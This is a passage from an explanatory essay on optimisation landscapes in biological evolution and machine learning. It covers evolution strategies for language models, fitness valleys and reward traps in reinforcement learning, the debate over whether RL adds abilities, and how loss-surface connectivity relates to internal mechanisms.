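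Larger populations have become practical too. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which reduces computation by building each random change from two thin matrices. They trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per step, and also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model about as well as GRPO. The small model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a transformer trained by gradient descent. The two models had different designs, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies were the better search, but it does show that they can train a language model from a random start.

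Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, trained models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their version of EGGROLL needs one measurement per random change instead of two. At 14 billion parameters, models trained with it scored about 8 percentage points higher than those trained with the original EGGROLL on each of two mathematics tests after the same running time. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that models trained with evolution strategies can solve a wider range of problems over repeated attempts than models trained with GRPO.

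### Why thirty copies can be enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of each step is useful. On a surface with a constant slope, each step moves the model an average of α along the gradient and about α√(n/N) sideways. With 7 billion parameters (n) and 30 copies (N), the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does uphill. The search can work only if most sideways directions hardly affect the reward.

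*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports this wandering in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four tasks in turn. If it is a random walk, the weights should be about α√(nT/N) from their starting point after T steps. With the paper's settings, this gives about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, almost exactly the measured distances. GRPO moved the weights only 1.0 and 1.8 units. The two methods reached similar accuracy when the model was trained on each task separately.

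The two solutions lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the starting model, but accuracy did not collapse at any of three points tested on the straight line between them. Both runs started from the same trained model, so this is weaker evidence of connectivity than a path between networks trained from different random starts. With evolution strategies, the wandering also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 77.5% to 73.8%, while accuracy rose slightly with GRPO. Some directions that were flat for the training tasks evidently affected performance on other tasks.

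A model can improve even when all of its altered copies are worse. Dailey and colleagues observed this for most of training when they fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown. In many dimensions, random changes all have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers each copy's score by about the same amount. If that drop is 10 points and the slope adds or subtracts a point or two, every copy scores worse than the original, but their ranking still shows which way is uphill. Averaging 30 changes then cancels most of the sideways movement, and with it most of the drop caused by curvature.

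Whitelam's algorithm would stop here, because it keeps the parent when every offspring is worse. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 changes, shortened to the length of a normal step. The model still improved, but less than with the average. Natural selection has no direct equivalent of this averaging, so a population could not do as well on the same surface as evolution strategies do.

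Large random changes can also send the search in the wrong direction. Kaya and Hashemi proved that EGGROLL's average step follows the gradient exactly on quadratic surfaces, whatever the size of the changes. But they constructed another surface where the average step leads away from a local optimum, because the changes reach beyond the region where the surface is approximately quadratic.

Most of these experiments started from models that gradient descent had already trained, so we can learn little from them about building a language model's circuits from scratch. Even so, they are strong evidence against the idea that a search without gradients must get stuck in a space with billions of dimensions, and they suggest that the shape of the loss surface makes a large difference.

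### Is natural selection equivalent to gradient descent?

People have gone further than results like Whitelam's and debated online whether natural selection is mathematically equivalent to stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The argument for equivalence relies on a continuous genome, a fixed fitness function and tiny mutations that are equally likely in every direction. If fitter mutants are more likely to replace their parents, the average step points up the fitness gradient. The argument also applies to larger populations that exchange genes, if mutations are too small to affect one another's chances of spreading.

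The main critic accepted that both processes search locally and involve randomness, but objected to the word "equivalent". The noise in SGD comes from the choice of training examples, which can make parameters move together. If every example pushes two weights in the same proportion, SGD always changes them in that proportion, while random mutations change them independently. The slope also affects step size differently in selection than in SGD. The critic added that the proof was bound to produce the gradient direction, because nothing else in the model distinguishes one direction from another.

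The critic also expected a population on a network's surface to split into separate lineages at saddles, and so to resemble many training runs instead of one. The proof's defender replied that gene exchange could hold the population together, and that the model left out the formation of new species by design. The defender considered differences in noise and step size minor, since practical versions of gradient descent differ in these ways too, and had said from the start that real natural selection does not fully satisfy the proof's assumptions.

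The proof shows that the two processes have the same average direction under certain conditions. That is useful but much weaker than equivalence, so the critic is right to object to the word. For fitness valleys, the most important condition is that mutations are tiny. The population in the two-site example gets stuck because it can't take a small step towards both mutations at once, and the proof assumes that it can.

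### What brings the barriers back

Natural selection comes closest to following a slope when many genes each have a small effect on a trait, as with height. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, describes this with the Lande equation, which in matrix form is

change in average traits = C ∇ log W

W is fitness, and C is a table of how much the traits vary and how strongly they vary together. The population climbs the fitness gradient, but moves furthest in directions where its members already differ.

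To apply the equation to DNA, Vanchurin assigns coordinates to the letters and fills in the space between them with a smooth surface, which can be done in many ways. No organism can have a letter halfway between A and G, so a smooth path upwards may pass entirely through genotypes that don't exist. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2021) has the same limitation. It treats fitness as a negative loss and evolution as a learning algorithm, which lets the two fields use the same terms but doesn't change which genotypes are neighbours.

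Real mutations differ from Whitelam's in ways that can restore barriers. A computer can change two weights together as easily as one. But if a particular DNA change occurs once in a billion births, two such changes occur together only about once in 10¹⁸ births.

The size of a mutation's effect matters as well. A search at x = 0.4 on the smooth bowl f(x) = x² is stuck if it can only jump by exactly 1 in either direction, because both jumps raise the loss. The surface has no barrier, and smaller jumps would take the search to the bottom.

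The smaller a population is, the larger an improvement must be for selection to act on it. In the four-part circuit described earlier, weights of 0.01 reduce the loss by about 10⁻⁸ compared with having no circuit. Gradient descent can build on that reduction, but drift would swamp an equal gain in fitness in any population much smaller than 100 million.

The available mutations are part of the search method, but they also determine which points on the surface are neighbours, so the two explanations overlap. Selection can descend a network's loss surface when each mutation can change many parameters slightly, and gradient descent would lose much of its advantage if it had to change one parameter at a time by a fixed amount.

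### Evolution as movement between saddles

A population can also go a long time with little change even when no fitness valley blocks it. Bakhtin, Katsnelson, Wolf and Koonin (2021) model evolution as long periods of stasis near saddles, separated by fast moves from one saddle to the next.

These saddles are in the space of genotype frequencies. When every organism has the same genotype, selection cannot change the frequencies, so the population stays at that point. Less fit mutants tend to die out, which returns the population to the same point, but a fitter mutant can multiply and move the population away from it. Unlike the loss at a saddle in a loss landscape, average fitness need not be flat here. The population stays because it contains no copies of the fitter genotype, much as two weights at exactly zero receive no gradient.

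A population can wait much longer for a successful mutation than the mutation then takes to spread. In a population of a million, a mutation with a 1% advantage takes about 2,800 generations to spread from one organism to nearly all. If it arises once in a billion births, it appears about every 1,000 generations, and 98 times out of 100 it dies out by chance. The population therefore waits about 50,000 generations for one that succeeds, while a network with two small but nonzero weights has no such wait.

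## When reinforcement learning meets valleys again

Reinforcement learning can bring that wait back. A network that learns to predict text is shown the right next word in every example, even if it assigned that word almost no probability. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that did better than average more likely. An action the policy never tries adds nothing to the slope, however good it is. An action that earns a reward only in combination with another scores poorly while the other is rare, which is enough to create a barrier.

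### Two yes/no choices

Suppose a policy makes two independent yes/no choices. It gets a reward of 0.6 for saying no to both, 0 for saying yes to exactly one, and 1 for saying yes to both. If it says yes to the first with probability p and to the second with probability q, its expected reward is

J = 0.6(1 − p)(1 − q) + pq

The slope of expected reward is 1.6q − 0.6 for p and 1.6p − 0.6 for q. Choosing yes more often in the first choice therefore increases expected reward only if q is above 0.375. If both probabilities start below 0.375, training lowers them until the policy always chooses no.

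| Starting value of p and q | Expected reward at the start | Slope for each | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.424 | −0.28 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.384 | −0.12 | 0.6 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 (a saddle) |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | +0.20 | 1 |

This is reciprocal sign epistasis between actions instead of mutations. If training adjusts p and q directly, it ends on the lower peak whenever p + q starts below 0.75, which is true of 28% of possible starting points.

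Continuous parameters do not help here as they did in the two-weight network, where moving both weights together lowered the loss. A policy with p = q = 0.01 picks yes for both choices about once in 10,000 attempts and for exactly one choice about 198 times. The failures outweigh the rare success, so raising p and q together from zero also lowers the expected reward at first.

An engineer who already knew the answer could remove the barrier by training the policy to imitate that answer. The loss would be −ln p − ln q, which falls as either probability rises, whatever the value of the other. The policy and its two parameters are the same in both cases, so the barrier comes from the training signal.

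A population also has an advantage over the policy. One organism with both mutations is enough to cross the valley, because selection can copy it whole. A policy that happens to output yes twice only becomes slightly more likely to do so again, and the next few failures can undo the change.

### A flat way out that no gradient follows

Now let the second choice depend on the first. After a first yes, the policy says yes again with probability r. After a first no, it always says no again. The expected reward becomes

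J = 0.6(1 − p) + pr

At p = 0 the reward is 0.6 whatever r is, because the policy never reaches the situation in which r matters. r can therefore rise from 0 to 1 without lowering the reward, and once it is above 0.6, raising p increases the reward. This gives a flat path out of the old trap. A population could drift along such a path, but gradient ascent stays where it is because the slope for r equals p, which is zero here.

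Most neural policies keep every probability above zero because they adjust log-odds instead of probabilities. If p starts at 0.01 and r at 0.1, training with exact slopes escapes the valley, but only after p falls to about 0.00007 while r slowly climbs to 0.6. When p is lowest, the policy picks yes for the first choice about once in 14,000 attempts. A learner that estimates the slope from a few hundred attempts will usually never see that happen.

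### Four ways to stall

Engineers often say that a stalled run is trapped in a local optimum, but at least four different things can stall one:

- At a true local optimum, every small change lowers the expected reward, as at p = q = 0 in the first example.
- In a flat region, small changes make no difference, often because every attempt fails.
- On a cliff or a fractal surface, the slope changes so abruptly that it is a poor guide to even a short step.
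- With a noisy gradient, a good slope exists, but the learner has too few attempts to measure it.

More attempts reduce the noise and can reveal a faint slope in a nearly flat region, but they don't help training escape a true local optimum.

Flat regions are common when the reward is all or nothing. GRPO makes a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every score is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward gradient. With a success rate of one in 1,000 and groups of 16, every attempt in a group fails more than 98% of the time.

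*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the signal by training the same kind of image classifier in different ways on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With ordinary training, which uses the correct label, the classifier improved steadily. With a standard reinforcement learning method, which gave a reward of 1 for guessing the right class and 0 otherwise, it made little progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of guesses per image.

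The reason is that ordinary training gives hard examples more weight. If p is the chance of success, reward training follows the slope of p, while ordinary training follows the slope of ln p, which is 1/p times as steep. For an image that the network gets right once in 1,000 attempts, the slope of ln p is 1,000 times as steep. The paper's method, MaxRL, averages over only the successful attempts, while the standard method averages over all of them. MaxRL's average gets closer to the slope of ln p as the number of attempts grows, and with enough attempts MaxRL nearly matched ordinary training. MaxRL still learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails.

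### Cliffs and fractal surfaces

Before reinforcement learning became a standard way to train language models, researchers mostly studied reward landscapes in games and simulated robots. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted the landscapes of 27 standard environments: five simple control tasks, ten simulated robots and twelve Atari games. They trained a policy in each, changed its parameters slightly and measured the average reward.

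Easy tasks tended to have broad, smooth peaks. Several games with rare rewards had large flat regions and were very noisy elsewhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must do many things right before scoring, the standard deviation of the reward averaged more than five times its mean.

They also followed the gradient itself, which they estimated from a million steps of play. In almost every environment they found occasional cliffs, where the reward held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. To check whether cliffs affect training, they trained 12 policies at cliffs and 12 elsewhere for a few more steps. With A2C, an older algorithm, the policies at cliffs got worse under all eight settings tested, by up to 8.5%, while the others improved under seven.

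PPO, which limits how much the policy can change in one update, stayed within 0.4% of its starting reward at cliffs and elsewhere. This supports the idea that small steps prevent falls. But PPO hardly improved the other policies either, so the test doesn't show that it learns better. Some settings were also chosen to make sure the steps reached the cliffs, and the test didn't measure how often this happens in normal training.

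A surface can be too rough to have a slope at all. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, studied control tasks with chaotic motion, in which two nearly identical paths separate by a factor of e^(λt) after t steps. Reinforcement learning usually discounts costs and rewards t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. If λ is greater than −ln γ, the paths separate faster than the discount shrinks the difference. A parameter change of size d can then change the total cost by an amount proportional to

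d^(−ln γ / λ)

If the distance between paths grows by 5% per step and γ is 0.99, the exponent is about 0.2. Changing a parameter by one millionth could then change the objective by about 0.06 times a constant. With γ = 0.9, the exponent would be above 1 and this source of roughness would disappear.

Wang and colleagues tested three simulated machines. The cost surface was smooth for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-jointed arm, they estimated an exponent of about 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For a one-legged hopping robot, the cost along the gradient was almost a straight line at γ = 0.8 but extremely jagged at γ = 0.99.

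The formula gives a worst case, and some chaotic systems still have smooth costs. The experiments also added up the cost over only the first 1,000 steps, and the paper notes that the surface is smooth when the number of steps is finite and the motion is differentiable. The plots therefore show a surface too jagged for training steps of practical size, which is enough to hurt training, but they don't show that no gradient exists. Language models are different because they choose from a finite vocabulary and stop after a finite number of tokens, so their expected reward is a smooth function of the token probabilities.

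### A landscape without traps

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning, but usually only the final answer earns a reward. *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) proves that, for one family of tasks, the landscape is not full of traps despite this limited signal.

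In each task, the policy multiplies a sequence of symbols using a table in which every row and column contains each symbol once. With two symbols, the task is to compute the parity of the sequence. The policy writes one token per step and gets a reward of 1 only if the last token is the correct product. The earlier tokens serve as working memory, and the policy gets no instructions about what to write there.

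In the simplest version, the policy is a lookup table. Each step has its own entries, one for each combination of the current input symbol and the policy's last token, and the matching entry determines the next token. Rubin and Ringel prove that if all input sequences are equally likely, changing one entry at a time can turn any such table into a perfect one without ever lowering the expected reward.

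The proof looks for collisions, in which the policy writes the same token for two different running products and so loses the information it needs. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the first step with a collision. There are as many tokens as possible products, so if two products share a token, at least one token is unused.
2. The policy never reads the next step's entries for the unused token, so changing them costs nothing. Set them to the best continuation for one of the two products.
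3. Switch that product to the unused token. The reward cannot fall, because the new continuation is at least as good as the old one.
4. Repeat until no collisions remain, then correct any wrong entries at the last step.

The trick resembles the three-neuron example, in which an idle neuron turned around while its output weight was zero. It also shares the weakness of the flat path in the two-choice example. The gradient is exactly zero for an entry that the policy never reads, so if no change to a table improves performance directly, gradient training cannot make the preparatory change.

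Rubin and Ringel compared two searches. The first tried random changes to single entries and, in effect, accepted any that did not lower the reward. The second was an idealised form of RLVR that gradually shifted probability towards better actions. Both used exact expected rewards, so neither was affected by sampling noise. The table shows how many runs reached a perfect reward.

| Task | Random changes | Idealised RLVR | Idealised RLVR with resets |
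|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 symbols | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Ordinary group of five elements, 8 symbols | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Irregular table of five elements, 8 symbols | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Three tasks with a wider view of the input | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Policy that sees three symbols ahead | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

For the first 100 cycles, the resets replaced 2% of the usable entries with random ones every ten rounds. Even in the last row, they raised the average reward from 0.76 to 0.94.

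This is good evidence that RLVR can fail on a landscape with no traps. Rubin and Ringel attribute the gap to plateaus. The random search keeps moving between equally good tables, while RLVR spreads its probability evenly over equally good actions and stops there. Random search can also be slow, and one run needed about 50,000 passes through its table to cross a plateau.

They also trained a small transformer from scratch, rewarding only the last token. The sequences began at one symbol and grew longer as accuracy improved. Some runs added a bonus for keeping the model's choices random. With no bonus, or a bonus of up to 0.1, no run stayed above a length of two symbols. With a bonus of 0.3, five of eight runs on the ordinary group and three of eight on the irregular table passed 95% accuracy at eight symbols. Parity stayed at chance with that bonus, but two of five runs solved it with a bonus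 of 1.

The transformer had to estimate its gradients from samples, and Rubin and Ringel used the growing sequences to keep the signal above the noise. They didn't measure how much of the difficulty came from noise, so the evidence for flat ground as a cause is stronger than the evidence for noise. The bonuses that worked were also 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and they expect such bonuses would probably damage a pretrained model.

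### What puts the traps back

The proof requires each table entry to serve only one purpose. Rubin and Ringel broke this condition by making the policy use the same entries at every step. A token that is idle at one step may then be in use at another, so preparing it can do harm. All 12 random searches stopped short of a perfect reward, at between 0.83 and 0.98, and an exhaustive search of the surrounding flat region confirmed that ten of them were trapped. Geneticists call a similar constraint pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits.

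A transformer also uses the same weights at every step, but it can take a token's position into account. Rubin and Ringel took successful escape paths for tables with separate entries for each step, and trained transformers to imitate the successive tables along them. On 159 of the 180 straight lines between one network's weights and the next, the reward never dipped, and the largest dip on the others was about 0.002. A transformer's shared weights are therefore much less restrictive than a shared table. But supervised training moved the network along these paths, so the test shows that the paths exist, but not that reinforcement learning would find them.

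Correlated inputs also create traps, because they let a policy score well without using every input. In a parity task where each bit repeats the previous one 90% of the time, a policy can ignore one input and still score 0.90, or ignore two and score 0.82. Any first step towards the full solution lowers the reward, typically by 0.04.

Rubin and Ringel checked all 1.1 billion possible tables for sequences of eight bits. About 35 million were weak local maxima, meaning that no single change improved them, but only 2,432 of these were traps with no flat path out. About one random search in eight still ended in a trap, so the number of traps, like the number of fitness peaks, was a poor guide to how often searches got stuck.

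### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already tries, it might make a pretrained model more reliable without teaching it anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the model solves it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

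Suppose a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% and lowers its rate on B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%. The trained model is more useful if it gets only one attempt, but it can no longer solve B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models were better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model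 learns from a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

With many attempts, a model can reach a correct answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some rare successes. The base model had used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hard school mathematics questions they checked from those it had solved. The trained model had done so on 23 of the 25 it had solved. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's results, at least on that test.

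Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 competition problems. Training on worked solutions increased the number of problems solved, and further reinforcement learning did not. But after each stage of training, the model solved some problems that the previous model had not, and failed some that the previous model had solved. Some of this may be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 640 attempts about 53% of the time.

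Two papers from 2026 show that the narrowing can be avoided. Cai, Fang and colleagues first found the problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. They showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these, then used ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Since the teacher's solutions contained new information, this is better evidence for combining such solutions with reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone.

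MaxRL uses no teacher. After MaxRL training on about 50,000 mathematics problems, two models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters had higher pass@k than their base models in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO's pass@k fell off at large k. This result is the stronger reply to Yue and colleagues because it suggests much of the narrowing comes from how training weights easy and hard problems.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Yue and colleagues described the methods of their time and called for better exploration and longer training. Cai, Fang and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what models could solve. The starting model also matters. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that the same kind of training has worked less well on Llama models than on Qwen models. Pass@k also doesn't distinguish a new ability from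 a very rare old one. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, it has arguably created the ability for practical purposes, even though the base model could in principle have produced the same answer.

### Remedies and their counterparts in evolution

A curriculum rewards easier tasks first, much as digital organisms evolved the EQU function only when simpler functions also earned rewards. Partial credit can do the same within one task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a small language model that learned to answer questions with a search tool. The researchers compared a reward for exact answers only with two rewards that gave credit for partly correct answers. The exact-answer reward gave the worst results in all three runs, even when the researchers scored the model only on exact answers.

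Partial credit can also create a trap. In the two-choice example, the reward of 0.6 for saying no twice creates the barrier. If that reward were zero, J would be pq, and neither slope would ever be negative. To avoid this trap, the credit has to go to steps that lead towards the full solution.

Guidance from a stronger model can make up for missing reward. In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) let a stronger model influence the learner's next word mainly where the learner was uncertain. They argue that a learner must find at least one correct solution to get any signal, and preferably several different ones so that it doesn't soon settle on a narrow set. Copying an expert's whole solutions helps the learner find a correct one but can reduce the variety it finds. Evolution has no expert, although bacteria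 sometimes acquire working genes from other species.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its choices uncertain. For a choice with probability p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the bonus is a constant τ times the total entropy of the choices. In the first two-choice example, the trap disappears when τ is above about 0.208. With τ = 0.21, training from any start ends with both probabilities near 0.99. With τ = 0.5, they end near 0.79, and the expected reward is only about 0.65. An engineer can avoid this loss of reward by starting with a large bonus and slowly reducing it, as in simulated annealing. Mutation similarly maintains variation in a population by reintroducing variants that selection removes, though most of them reduce fitness.

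Resets act more like mutations in an unused gene. A random change to an entry that the policy never reads doesn't affect performance and may become useful later. This worked very well in lookup tables, but a neural network has no separate entries to reset. Rubin and Ringel instead tried relabelling the transformer's output tokens occasionally. Accuracy on sequences of up to two symbols rose from 42% to 54%, but none of the eight runs solved the task.

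Novelty search scores a policy by how differently it behaves from earlier policies, not by how much reward it earns. It can cross both a barrier and a flat region, because neither affects the novelty score. In the two-choice example, it would soon try all four combinations. With 30 yes/no choices there are about a billion combinations, and most are new but not useful. Milder versions add a curiosity bonus to the ordinary reward. Sullivan and colleagues mention this as one way to deal with flat surfaces. Natural selection rewards novelty only in special cases, such as when a rare type escapes a parasite that has adapted to the common one.

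Engineers can also train several different policies at once. In the two-choice example, a single run from a random starting point ends on the lower peak 28% of the time, but ten independent runs all end there only about three times in a million. Wright's shifting balance relied on many partly isolated populations for the same reason. Spreading the best solution is easier for engineers than for Wright's populations, because engineers can copy a policy whole, without recombination breaking it up.

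The attempts that GRPO compares all come from the same policy, so they are not a population of this kind. An unusual attempt that fails leaves no descendants that could later build on it and succeed, so this kind of training has no close equivalent of stochastic tunnelling. Evolution strategies vary the model itself, but they average the copies into one model after every step, so a less successful variant has no separate line of descent either.

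## What the shape of a landscape says about internal structure

A search that avoids every trap will reach good performance, but very different designs may perform equally well. Some researchers still hope to predict the internal structure of organisms and AI systems from what selection rewards. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme for proving such predictions. A selection theorem is a result about which internal structures selection will produce in a broad class of environments. "Selection" here includes natural selection, neural network training and competition for profit.

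### What selection theorems prove

Wentworth's main example is the coherence theorems, a family of results about betting. A betting strategy is dominated if another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. According to the theorems, any strategy that isn't dominated makes the same choices as an agent that assigns probabilities to outcomes and maximises its expected utility. But the theorems cover only the choices, so a plain list of which bets to accept could avoid being dominated without containing any probabilities or utilities. Wentworth acknowledges that coherence theorems don't describe real agents well.

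Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that agents with low average regret, meaning a small average shortfall from the best possible performance, must have world models and a memory that works like a set of beliefs. Older results showed that an agent can act optimally by using a model of its world, but left open whether it could do as well without one.

Wentworth's definition also covers theorems about "broad" optima or "most" optima. Under these theorems, some good solutions may lack the structure, so whether the theorems apply depends on which solution the search finds.

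### Four steps from landscape to structure

Suppose we expect a search to build some structure because the structure performs well. The prediction needs four steps, and each can fail:

1. The structure performs well by the measure that the search uses. This fails if training rewards something other than what the theorem assumes.
2. A path leads to the structure from the starting point. Reciprocal sign epistasis can block every path for a population, and rare successes can do the same in reinforcement learning.
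3. The search takes that path. In the three-site landscape described at the start, half of all adaptive walks ended on the lower peak although an accessible path led to the higher one. A circuit with many necessary parts may also take too long to form.
4. The search doesn't drift on to an equally good solution. Populations drift along neutral networks, and a language model can replace the attention heads in a circuit while its behaviour stays nearly the same.

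If every agent that performs well must have a certain structure, as in a theorem like Nayebi's, then training only has to reach that performance to produce the structure. Large networks are more likely to reach it because their loss landscapes have fewer traps. This gives some reason to expect such theorems to apply more often to gradient descent than to evolution. However, the agent must perform well in the environments that the theorem covers, which may be more varied than its training data.

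For other selection theorems, fewer barriers mostly help with the second step. They may even weaken the fourth step, because a connected low-loss region gives the search more solutions to move to that are equally good.

### One valley with many mechanisms

A model with two weights shows how little the absence of traps reveals about mechanism. Each input has two features, s and t, which are either 1 or −1. The correct answer is s, but t equals s in all the training data. The model outputs as + bt, so its loss is

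½(1 − a − b)²

This surface has no barriers and no bad local minima. Its lowest points form the line a + b = 1, where the loss is zero. At (1, 0) on this line, the model uses only s, and at (0, 1) it uses only t. If t later becomes the opposite of s, the first model is always right and the second is always wrong.

Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the starting point determines the mechanism. From (0.4, 0), training ends at (0.7, 0.3), and from (0, 0.4), it ends at (0.3, 0.7). When t is the opposite of s, only the model with weights (0.7, 0.3) gives answers with the correct sign.

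More varied data would distinguish between the mechanisms. If t is the opposite of s in a fraction q of the examples, the only setting with zero loss is (1, 0). The curvature is then 2q along the former zero-loss line and 2(1 − q) across it. With q = 1% and a learning rate of 0.1, the error across the line halves in about three steps, while the error along it takes about 350. Training therefore reaches low loss long before it reaches the right mechanism.

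### When barriers separate strategies

Barriers sometimes reveal differences in mechanism. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of their training data and the initial weights of a small final layer.

One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another. "The dog was scared by the cat" doesn't follow from "The dog scared the cat", although the main words are the same. The copies did similarly well on ordinary test sentences, but some were much worse on tricky pairs like this one. Juneja and colleagues compared the five best and five worst copies on these pairs. Copies within each group were generally well connected by straight lines, while lines between the groups tended to cross a barrier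 in the ordinary test loss.

Sorting a larger set of copies by these barriers revealed two clusters. Copies in the smaller cluster relied on shared words regardless of order, while those in the larger one took account of syntax but used other shortcuts. A copy's cluster predicted its score on the tricky pairs far better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

On a second task, recognising paraphrases, copies near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved towards the better cluster as training continued, but those near the centre of a cluster settled more firmly into it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the clusters are separate local minima that trap training runs. There is good evidence that runs stay in their clusters, but barriers on the straight lines between clusters don't rule out a curved path that avoids them.

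Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, looked for curved paths between networks with different mechanisms. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. To create dissimilar networks, they added to photographs a small box whose position indicated the correct class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while networks trained without them ignored them.

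Curved low-loss paths connected the two kinds of network, but straight ones did not, even after the researchers matched the networks' neurons. They also note that earlier proofs that solutions are connected in networks with enough extra parameters hold even if the solutions use completely different mechanisms. This is the clearest evidence against inferring from a connected landscape that its solutions share a single mechanism.

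Their narrower conjecture is that two solutions must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after allowing for the network's symmetries. The allowance for symmetries is essential. In the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)², the settings (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function, but the loss halfway between them is about 300. Zhao and colleagues derive examples in which the barrier between such equivalent settings can be arbitrarily high.

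The line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in the model with features s and t shows that the converse of the conjecture is false. Lubana and colleagues mention such linear models as exceptions, but exceptions can also occur in larger networks. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) reordered the neurons of two networks so that their computations interfered as little as possible, and then added their weights together. The merged network behaved roughly like the two originals with their outputs added, even when one had learned handwritten digits and the other items of clothing, so one set of weights can run two mechanisms side by side.

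### A mechanism that survives fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues also tested whether further training removes an unwanted mechanism. They trained networks on photographs, 60% of which had the telltale box, then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 photographs without boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning at modest learning rates usually left the network linearly connected to its original weights, and it still relied on the box.

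Their alternative method rewards the network for having a barrier on the straight line back to its original weights. It also encourages the network to represent photographs the same way with and without boxes. The table shows test accuracy after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Test photographs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for its class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
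| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced at random | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, high accuracy means that the network relies on the box instead of the picture. Ordinary fine-tuning gave slightly better accuracy on photographs without boxes, so someone who tested only those would have chosen the network with the wrong mechanism. Both parts of the new method were important, so the barrier alone doesn't explain its success.

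### How similar are independent runs?

Language models trained from different random seeds are often more alike than we might expect if a connected region can hold many mechanisms. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that training followed a highly consistent course across seeds and sizes, although a few runs were outliers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds and found strikingly similar large-scale internal structure, with smaller differences that it did not explain.

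The models' predictions are less consistent. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models trained from different seeds first became more alike, then diverged sharply and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, and the smallest never converged again.

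Researchers can also copy a partly trained network and finish training the copies on different random batches. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that copies made later in training tend to end up linearly connected. Much of the choice between solutions therefore seems to happen early. But the survey cautions that networks without a barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

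Connectedness doesn't explain why runs resemble one another, so something else must make some solutions more likely than others. One candidate is volume, the share of all genotypes or parameter settings that produce a given result.

### Common phenotypes arise first

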